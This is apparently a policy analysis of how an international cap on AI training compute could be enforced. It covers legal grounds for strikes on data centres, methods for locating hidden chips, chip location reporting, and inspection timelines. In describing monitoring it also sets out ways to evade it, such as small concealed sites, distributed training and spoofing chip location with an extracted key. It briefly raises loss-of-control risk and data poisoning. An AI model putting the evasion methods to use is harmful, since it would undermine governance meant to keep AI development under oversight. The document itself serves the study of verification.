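The permission to use force is legally uncertain even between parties to the treaty. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, but it is less clear that it can agree now to be bombed years later, when it may object. Most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot waive by agreement, and the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with such a norm. Defenders of advance consent reply that force does not violate the ban if the state has agreed to it.

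Two treaties illustrate the difficulty. The African Union's founding act lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but it has never used this power. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the clause when it invaded in 1974, while Cyprus denied that "action" could mean force. The MIRI draft removes that ambiguity by explicitly naming military action, but this makes the conflict with the ban on force harder to avoid.

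The parties' promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression would discourage disputes among coalition members after a strike. But if a member bombed a data centre in an outside state without a valid legal basis, the strike could count as an armed attack. The target could then lawfully defend itself and ask its allies for help.

Article XV of MIRI's proposed agreement requires a member that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. North Korea showed how a government can exploit a notice period. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. During the 12-month notice period, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge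 that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

The chip clause can bind a state even after it withdraws, because under the Vienna Convention withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose while the state was a member. If a government left with its chips in place, the coalition could go on taking countermeasures until the government dealt with the chips. But a government that gave up its chips, completed its withdrawal and later built new data centres would owe the coalition nothing.

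Article XV nevertheless provides that Protective Actions could continue against a former member. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. Those sanctions rested on the Security Council's authority, which can bind a state whether or not it belongs to the NPT. A coalition acting without the Council could not claim the same authority.

### Self-defence before an attack

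Article XII relies on self-defence to justify force against outsiders. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three views of when the right begins, according to Middle East Eye. Some lawyers allow force only after an attack has happened. Others also allow it against an imminent attack. A third group would allow force to prevent a more distant threat, especially one to a country's existence, but Milanovic writes that most international lawyers consider this position untenable. The MIRI draft calls its actions "pre-emptive", the usual word for stopping an imminent attack, but much of what it describes would be preventive, because it would stop a technology that nobody had yet used against anyone.

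The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that a British force from Canada burned in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the danger had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). Few lawyers now apply every word literally, but most still ask whether an attack is close and whether there are other ways to stop it.

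Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the nearest precedent for striking a facility because of what it might produce. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb, and that a strike after it had started up would spread radioactive material. The Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The resolution noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and recognised its right to redress, but the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel. The US ambassador said her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A coalition might have a better case against a state that had refused inspections for years. Even so, the Council was unwilling to accept that Israel could use force just because it would soon be too late to strike safely.

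The June 2025 strikes on Iran reopened the argument over when states may use force in self-defence. Israel attacked nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the first strikes, but such a breach does not by itself permit force. Israel claimed that this was its last chance to stop an Iranian bomb, and the United States claimed to be defending Israel. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that legal commentators found the American letter to the Security Council particularly weak on whether an attack was imminent.

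Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, analysed the claims in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Even on a generous view of imminence, he argues, a state must have persuasive evidence that its adversary could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and has taken concrete steps towards one, and it must have no other way to prevent the attack. Gill concludes that the strikes failed this test because observers disagreed about how close Iran was to a weapon, nothing public showed that it was preparing to use one, and negotiations were still under way. He also rejects the idea that a right to stop weapons programmes by force has developed since Osirak. Because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, nearly all states would have to accept such an exception, and they have not.

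The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defends the strikes by arguing that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* likewise defends the American part as the latest round of a continuing conflict. A compute coalition could seldom use this argument. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, but a country that had only trained AI models would not have attacked anyone.

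Political reactions to the American strikes were more favourable than most legal ones. According to Verfassungsblog, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the strikes did not break international law, and the German chancellor saw no reason to criticise them. Legal scholars signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog that called the strikes illegal. At the Security Council, China and other states also challenged their legality. China and the United States would have to reconcile very different views of when a state may strike before they could lead a coalition together.

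### Whether a training run could be an attack

A training run is a calculation that harms nobody abroad while it runs, whereas the ICJ reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, both American law professors, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. But they were writing about ordinary technological competition, and superintelligence might raise different issues.

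A coalition would have to argue that the finished system would make an attack imminent. If a government planned to use a superintelligent system to disarm its rivals, the case would resemble the one against Iran. The coalition would need evidence of both the plan and the system's ability to carry it out. A training run just above 10^24 FLOP would not meet that standard, since developers have already trained larger models without producing such a system. A far larger run might meet it if earlier versions of the system had shown dangerous abilities and the government had made threats.

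MIRI's main fear is that the developer will lose control of the system. This fits the law of self-defence less well, because a developer who means no harm is closer to the operator of an unsafe reactor than to an attacker. It is unsettled whether an armed attack requires hostile intent, but states have rarely applied the concept to accidents. A state facing grave and imminent peril can separately plead necessity, but under the International Law Commission's articles that plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and so cannot justify aggressive force.

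The best argument for the coalition is that it would have no later chance to act. Once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights to other sites, and a strike on the original data centre may achieve nothing. If the system could also destroy humanity, self-defence would come too late if the coalition waited for it to attack. This is a strong reason to reconsider the rule on imminence, but it depends on a forecast that experts dispute, and any government could make a similar forecast about a rival. States would probably accept a new exception only if nearly all of them shared MIRI's view of the danger, and in that case most would probably be willing to join the agreement anyway.

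States sometimes tolerate force without accepting that it was lawful. Gill gives the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 as possible examples. He thinks that for states to tolerate force in this way, a negotiated settlement must be almost impossible and the force must go no further than the emergency requires. A single strike on a data centre after long negotiations had failed might meet those conditions, but the coalition would still be breaking the law and asking other states to excuse it.

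### Cyber operations short of force

Sabotage by computer could avoid some of these problems. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model so that the model performs badly, would rarely count as a use of force. Physically destroying chips would be harder to defend legally. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, as a use of force, although no state has formally said so.

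An operation below that level can still violate the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that quietly slowing a rival's research might not be coercive. A coalition enforcing a cap would find this argument harder to use, because its purpose would be to make the target stop training. Some governments, including France and the Netherlands, also hold that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without coercion, while Britain denies that such a separate rule exists.

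The coalition could defend even a coercive operation as a countermeasure if the target was a party that had broken the agreement and the operation did not amount to a use of force. Its defence would be stronger if it locked the operators out of their chips than if it ruined the chips, because countermeasures should be reversible where possible. The coalition could not use this defence against an outsider that had broken no obligation.

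### Data centres as military targets

If a coalition bombed a data centre, the strike would begin an armed conflict, and the laws of war would apply in addition to the separate rules on when a state may use force. A coalition with a valid claim of self-defence could still violate the laws of war by hitting the wrong target.

The laws of war allow armies to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. A data centre becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applied this test to Iran's drone strikes on two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A site that runs military AI or processes intelligence would qualify, but one that trained a military model in the past would not, unless armed forces still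 used it or planned to. An attacker in doubt should presume the site is civilian.

The data centre a compute coalition most wants to destroy may belong to a company that is training a commercial model and has no connection to any army. However dangerous the model, the site would probably count as civilian under the present test, so attacking it would be unlawful. The coalition would have a better case against a military project, or against a company whose model the armed forces were about to adopt.

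Many data centres serve both military and civilian customers. Just Security describes two views of how to treat them. The United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective, so an attacker need not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss against the expected military advantage. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for instance if a hospital loses its computer systems. The effects can spread far beyond the building, as when a 2021 fire at a French data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

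Article XII would have parties limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, because they forbid an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission can't succeed any other way. Coalition members could not relax that rule by agreement among themselves.

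## Finding chips that have not been declared

A coalition can't act against a data centre it doesn't know about. Members would have to declare their chips when the agreement took effect, and most large companies would probably do so, because too many outsiders already know about their data centres. Monitors would then have to search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

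### Why hidden chips are the hardest to control

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three sub-problems. Monitors must keep declared facilities from breaking the limits, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored facility, and find existing chips that owners have not declared.

A coalition has crude fallbacks for declared facilities and new chips. If inspectors can't tell what a declared data centre is doing, they can stop all its chips at once by cutting its power. If the coalition loses track of new chips, it can halt production at the few companies that make them. Secret chip factories might become practical one day if a violation needed only a few simple chips. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

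Nobody can switch off a hidden facility before finding it, but control over new chips would at least stop the number of hidden chips from growing. The search would then be needed mainly at the start of the agreement, and the chips it missed would gradually wear out.

People who design agreements have focused more on monitoring declared sites than on finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of them complete agreements and four studies of verification. Two of the complete agreements, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method of finding hidden facilities. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, but legal objections or commercial secrecy could prevent a search that is technically possible. It also covers only specialised AI chips, leaving open whether someone could break the limits with consumer graphics cards.

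### Counting chips from sales records

A search can begin with the companies that sell chips. If a coalition knew how many chips each had shipped, it could subtract the declared chips and look for the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five major suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The first four are American, so a coalition that included the United States could get their records without the suspect state's consent, but it would need China's help to get Huawei's. Many chips also pass through server manufacturers and distributors, so the original seller may not know where they ended up.

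Epoch AI has made a rough public version of this count. Koopmanschap and Barten take these figures from it:

| Owner of the chips | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% (rounded) |

They also report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. So public researchers could identify the owner but not the location of at least 12.7 million chips.

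A chip can be untraced without being hidden. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the "other" group consists of the chips left over after researchers divided sales among the largest buyers. A small cloud company in that group may run its chips openly. The Chinese group consists of chips that Epoch AI infers went to companies in China, though it doesn't identify the companies.

Tracing is also inexact, because nobody followed individual serial numbers. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership figures, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue and gives each large customer a share, based on analysts' estimates and the customer's capital spending. It puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 21%, for example. An error of one percentage point across 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough to fill twenty sites with 10,000 chips each. The estimates can show who dominates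 the market, but they are too coarse to reveal a missing cluster. To find one, a coalition would need the sellers' shipping records, followed by physical counts. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and probably counts many of them under other owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is too high to the extent that these chips are scattered among many buyers, but it may be too low because identified companies could also hide part of their stock. If those companies failed to declare 1% of their chips, that would be another 157,000.

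Researchers have become better at locating chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public reports of more than 500 systems, which held an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In November 2025 Epoch AI began checking sites against satellite images and building permits, starting with 13 in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The latest estimate is 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

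The 46% is a share of computing capacity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15%, which is a share of chips. One new chip can do the work of several older ones. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. Because shipments are so large, the total of 20.2 million is already out of date. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

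Civilian researchers working mostly from public sources may therefore have located nearly half of the world's AI computing power. Governments with access to sales and customs records should do better. But the researchers started with the sites that were easiest to find, which nobody was trying very hard to hide.

### What satellites can see

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, so they are especially useful against a state that refuses inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on permits and company statements.

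Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually covers the roof or surrounds the building. Analysts can use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and then how many chips there are. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistakes about the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts' model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

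Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow the growth of a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, coloured streaks on the images of the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning, so the first building was probably in use. Later images showed water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts for computing. A coalition watching from the start would have had about 20 months' warning before the first chips ran. But the work began with an official ceremony, so although the case shows how well satellites can measure a known site, it does not test whether they can find a secret one.

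A site is harder to find when its cooling equipment is common on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of three sizes. The largest, a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would look odd. A facility a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

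Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, and that detection falls off sharply below that size. They base this threshold on Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that they rely on this single study. Four small sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and an intelligence agency with better images and more staff might find smaller facilities.

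Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt line could also be too optimistic. A program that recognises a data centre in a picture has an easier task than analysts who must search a whole country for one. Epoch AI warns that its survey may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

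The type of chip also affects how easy a hidden site is to see. According to Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A hidden site with Huawei's current chips would therefore need more cooling, and be easier to see, than one of equal computing power that used H100s. More efficient chips would need less cooling and make a site harder to see.

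### Electricity records, intelligence and informants

Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across. But they need access to the suspect state's airspace and, like satellites, can record only the outside of the building.

Electricity records can help identify a data centre, because it draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while an office uses much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of American businesses use about as much power as a data centre at that lower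 threshold. Monitors would also need help from local utilities, which have no record of sites that generate their own power.

False alarms are a serious problem because the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Combining detection methods reduces their number. Suppose satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary buildings, independently of each other. Among a million such buildings, either method alone would produce 10,000 false alarms, but both would flag only about 100 of the same buildings. The numbers in this example are invented, and real methods share more false alarms, since a supermarket with large refrigerators has both visible cooling equipment and steady power demand.

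Intelligence agencies can intercept communications without the suspect state's consent, but this is of limited help because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data over a network inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration and noise can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for searching a country.

People may be a better source, because building and running a secret data centre takes construction workers, engineers, researchers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. In 1986 a nuclear whistleblower, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's Dimona nuclear site, where he had been a technician. Israel sentenced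 him to 18 years in prison. To recruit informants despite such risks, a coalition would have to offer them money and a safe place to live.

Suppliers based outside the suspect state could also help without its agreement. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites. It also suggests that monitors use the design information of declared sites, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that the buildings have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. This check would require consent.

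A site's cost gives some idea of how many traces it would leave. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $3.8 billion. A government would find it hard to spend that much without many people noticing. A site of 0.1 megawatts would cost about $3.8 million, less than many ordinary office buildings.

A government that tried to hide a facility could weaken several of these methods at once. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They regard the estimate as very uncertain. There is little public research on concealment, and intelligence agencies don't reveal what they can detect.

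### Chips that report their own location

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should focus on tracking chips and their supply chain, because that is more reliable than trying to find secret buildings. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location.

In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.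 Replies to several servers in different places narrow down its location. Monitors would learn only the chip's general location, which some owners might find easier to accept than visits from inspectors.

The main weakness is the private key. Anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from an approved location while the real chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. A chip can also stop replying, in which case monitors would know that it was missing but not where it had gone.

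If manufacturers built location reporting into every new chip, the importing state wouldn't have to consent. Existing chips would need an additional processor, and anyone hiding chips would not hand them over to have one fitted. Location reporting would therefore be better at preventing new hidden capacity than at finding what already exists.

### Why the search gets harder with time

The training limit determines what size of site monitors must be able to find. The table below uses the earlier assumption that an H100 sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second.

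| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
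| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant, often on several buildings | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

The 100,000 H100-equivalents needed to pass 10^27 FLOP within eight months would be hard to conceal. Passing MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 100 H100-equivalents, and no satellite could distinguish the site housing them from an ordinary building. A coalition that adopted the MIRI draft would therefore have to rely mainly on records, informants and chip tracking. Runs just above 10^24 FLOP are a concern mainly because of what they might produce in a few years.

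Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a project that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 3,300 in a year, 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. In two years it could move from a building with conspicuous cooling towers to one that looked like a hospital. If the requirement only halved each year, this would take a little over three years. Better chips would shrink the site further because they do more work in the same space and with the same power.

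Distributed training makes large sites less necessary. The chips in a training run normally exchange results almost constantly, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Some newer methods have sites share results less often, so ordinary long-distance connections may be enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres. Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each would together have the computing power of one detectable facility, though they would probably train somewhat less efficiently.

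Splitting a project across several sites also gives monitors more chances to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Staff or documents there might lead them to the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, could still work when developers spread training over relatively small clusters.

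If chips were spread across smaller sites, satellite images would lose much more of their value than records and informants would. This is a reason to register chips early, while most are still in the large data centres of a few well-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Since all five are American, the US government could register most of the world's stock before anyone had to search for hidden sites.

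## Deciding that a violation has occurred, and in time

After a satellite image or an informant's tip gives a coalition grounds for suspicion, someone has to decide whether a state has broken the agreement, and soon enough for the answer to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should happen after detection. The MIRI draft sets out a procedure with deadlines in hours and days but leaves the main decisions to a vote that the suspect may be able to block.

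### From a question to a finding

Suppose electricity records show that a warehouse in a member state draws a steady 12 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The owner says the warehouse stores frozen food. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps monitors could take when evidence is this ambiguous, in order of increasing cost and tension.

They could start by asking for an explanation. Cold stores do draw steady power, and an equipment list might settle the matter. The paper cites arms control research that recommends a standing commission of experts for such questions. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972 for their first missile treaties, and it let them raise doubts in private.

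If the answer doesn't explain the discrepancy, monitors could open an inquiry into that one company or building. They would interview more staff and check more chips there than would be practical everywhere. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they have a plant recount all its material. The recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.

More intrusive checks would come next. To protect trade secrets, a routine test of a declared data centre might report only whether the centre's work complied with the rules. With the state's cooperation, monitors could set the test to report more detail. The company's own employees could then read the code, and foreign inspectors would read it only if doubts remained.

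In an emergency, monitors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared data centres during the investigation. This pause would immediately stop a forbidden run on declared chips, though at a high economic cost, but it would not affect chips at a hidden site.

A partial penalty is meant for a government that commits a series of possible violations, none clear enough to punish severely. Suppose monitors record five incidents and give each an even chance of being a real breach. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one was real is about 97%. But if all five readings came from one meter that may be faulty, so that they are either all real or all false, the chance is only 50%.

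The last step is a formal finding that a state is in breach, which the Executive Council makes under the MIRI draft. The Council could then impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

Taking the steps in order lets the coalition learn before it commits. If one suspected site in a hundred hides a forbidden run, and each check catches 90% of real violations but wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, the chance of a violation after one positive result is only about 15%. A second positive result from an independent check raises it to 77%, and a third to 98%.

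Monitors could also withhold the finished model while they investigate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that encrypts a model as it leaves the data centre, with one key from the developer and one from the monitors. The developer can't use the model until the monitors release their key, so delay harms the developer more than it harms the monitors. The method works only at sites with the encryption equipment, which excludes hidden sites.

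### Whose breach it was

In a rented data centre, one company owns the chips, a customer runs the job and a government regulates both, so any of them might be to blame for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using duties to report violations to help work out who is responsible. A cloud provider should notice a violation on its own machines before foreign monitors do. If it reports the customer, the evidence points to the customer, but if it stays silent, it becomes a suspect too. The same reasoning applies to a government and the companies on its territory. The MIRI draft imposes such a duty by requiring a government that discovers a run above the threshold to halt it and tell the Coalition Technical Body.

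Providers may also stay silent because they don't know that a violation has occurred. A customer could divide a run of 10^24 FLOP among five providers, each of which would see only 2 × 10^23. Monitors would have to examine billing records and network logs to learn what each provider could have known. A guilty government might report a company as a scapegoat once it realised that the coalition was watching, so a report is much better evidence of good faith if it arrives before the first foreign inquiry.

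International law treats a company's act as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled the company. Proving that can take years, but in the meantime the coalition can present its evidence to the government and ask it to stop the run and admit inspectors within a day. A government that agrees separates itself from the company, but if it refuses and protects the run, it takes on responsibility for it. The ICJ reasoned this way in 1980 about the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It did not attribute the original attack to Iran, but it held Iran responsible for the occupation once the country's leaders had endorsed it.

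### The clocks in the MIRI draft

Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter period because digital developments happen quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

An accuser who is still dissatisfied can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host government must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the Technical Body would keep lists of acceptable people. Each party would be limited to 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

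A state that went through every stage would wait at least six days to enter the building. It could save five of those days by requesting an inspection immediately, which Article X allows when there is credible information. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's vote, the inspectors' report or the final ruling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that speeding up a technical check by a few hours may not help much if political deliberation takes days.

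The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection easier to start. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. But the host can keep inspectors outside the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Despite the easier start, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. States could be just as reluctant to request inspections under a compute agreement, even if it gave inspectors fast access.

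### When the suspect sits on the Council

The United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil, a finding against itself, a call for sanctions or an order to pause a training run. Either could also use its veto to protect an ally.

A Council member would also get early warning of the case against it. Article X requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre, the Chinese government would receive the report and might work out who had sent it. The draft also requires the Technical Body to protect whistleblowers' identities but doesn't explain how to reconcile the two rules. A cautious informant would probably go directly to a foreign intelligence service.

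The other superpower could still act alone. It would have its own intelligence and its own inspectors at declared large training sites, and it could impose sanctions. It could also take Protective Actions under Article XII, including bombing, without a vote. The draft does require agreement for an inspection, and a government that couldn't get inspectors into a site would have fewer ways to test its suspicions before it considered force.

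Excluding the suspect from the vote would not help much while the Council has two members, since the accuser would then decide alone. It would be better to give each superpower a fixed number of inspections that it could use in the other's territory without asking anyone. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did this, letting each side inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years. Washington and Beijing would have to extend the right to undeclared sites, which is harder to accept because an inspection could serve as cover for espionage.

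A finding of breach needs more independence than an inspection does. Technical experts from several other states could publish their findings on the chips and the training run, and governments could then decide on penalties. A superpower could reject the experts' conclusion but could not keep the other members from hearing it.

### How far a run could get

The time available depends on the number of chips. The table below assumes that each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly less than in the earlier tables, because large clusters lose time to faults and communication. The last column gives the total computation if the coalition takes 30 days to stop the run.

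| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | FLOP completed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | 10^26 |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and higher efficiency, which make an H100 about 2.5 times as fast. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

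With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI procedure could catch a violator with 1,000 chips mid-run if monitors noticed the run early. A violator with 10,000 chips could finish before its explanation was due, and one with 100,000 could finish before it had to acknowledge the complaint. With a limit of 10^27, 100,000 chips would need more than nine months, which leaves time for an inspection and several rounds of diplomacy.

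The MIRI draft sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in about three days. The cluster's owner would start from a finished model, which might be more capable than any it could train from scratch within the limits.

But crossing a threshold is not itself a catastrophe, because a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would probably resemble existing ones. If the coalition discovered such a run a month late, it could still penalise the state and remove its chips. The danger grows if the run continues. A site with 100,000 chips that passes 10^24 FLOP in its first seven hours will reach about 100 times that amount within a month. The coalition therefore needs to know how large a run could become before anyone could stop it, as well as when it would cross the threshold.

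For large declared sites, checks have to happen before training starts. The MIRI draft requires developers to submit their code, data and an estimate of total computation before the American and Chinese inspectors can approve a run above 10^22 FLOP. The Technical Body could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. If monitors could not tell whether a site's chips were doing forbidden work, the chips would have to stay off, even if nobody had proved a violation.

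A seven-hour breakout also leaves no time to convene the Council. Inspectors at the largest sites would need authority to stop the chips without waiting for its approval, and the Council would then review the decision within perhaps three days. Neither superpower should be able to veto the stop during that period. Idling 100,000 H100s for three days would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in one of its calculations. The cost to hospitals or businesses that relied on the data centre could be higher, so the site would need a way to keep essential services running.

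Emergency measures of this kind don't exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement on detecting and responding to computing emergencies today, but might be able to after five years of serious work.

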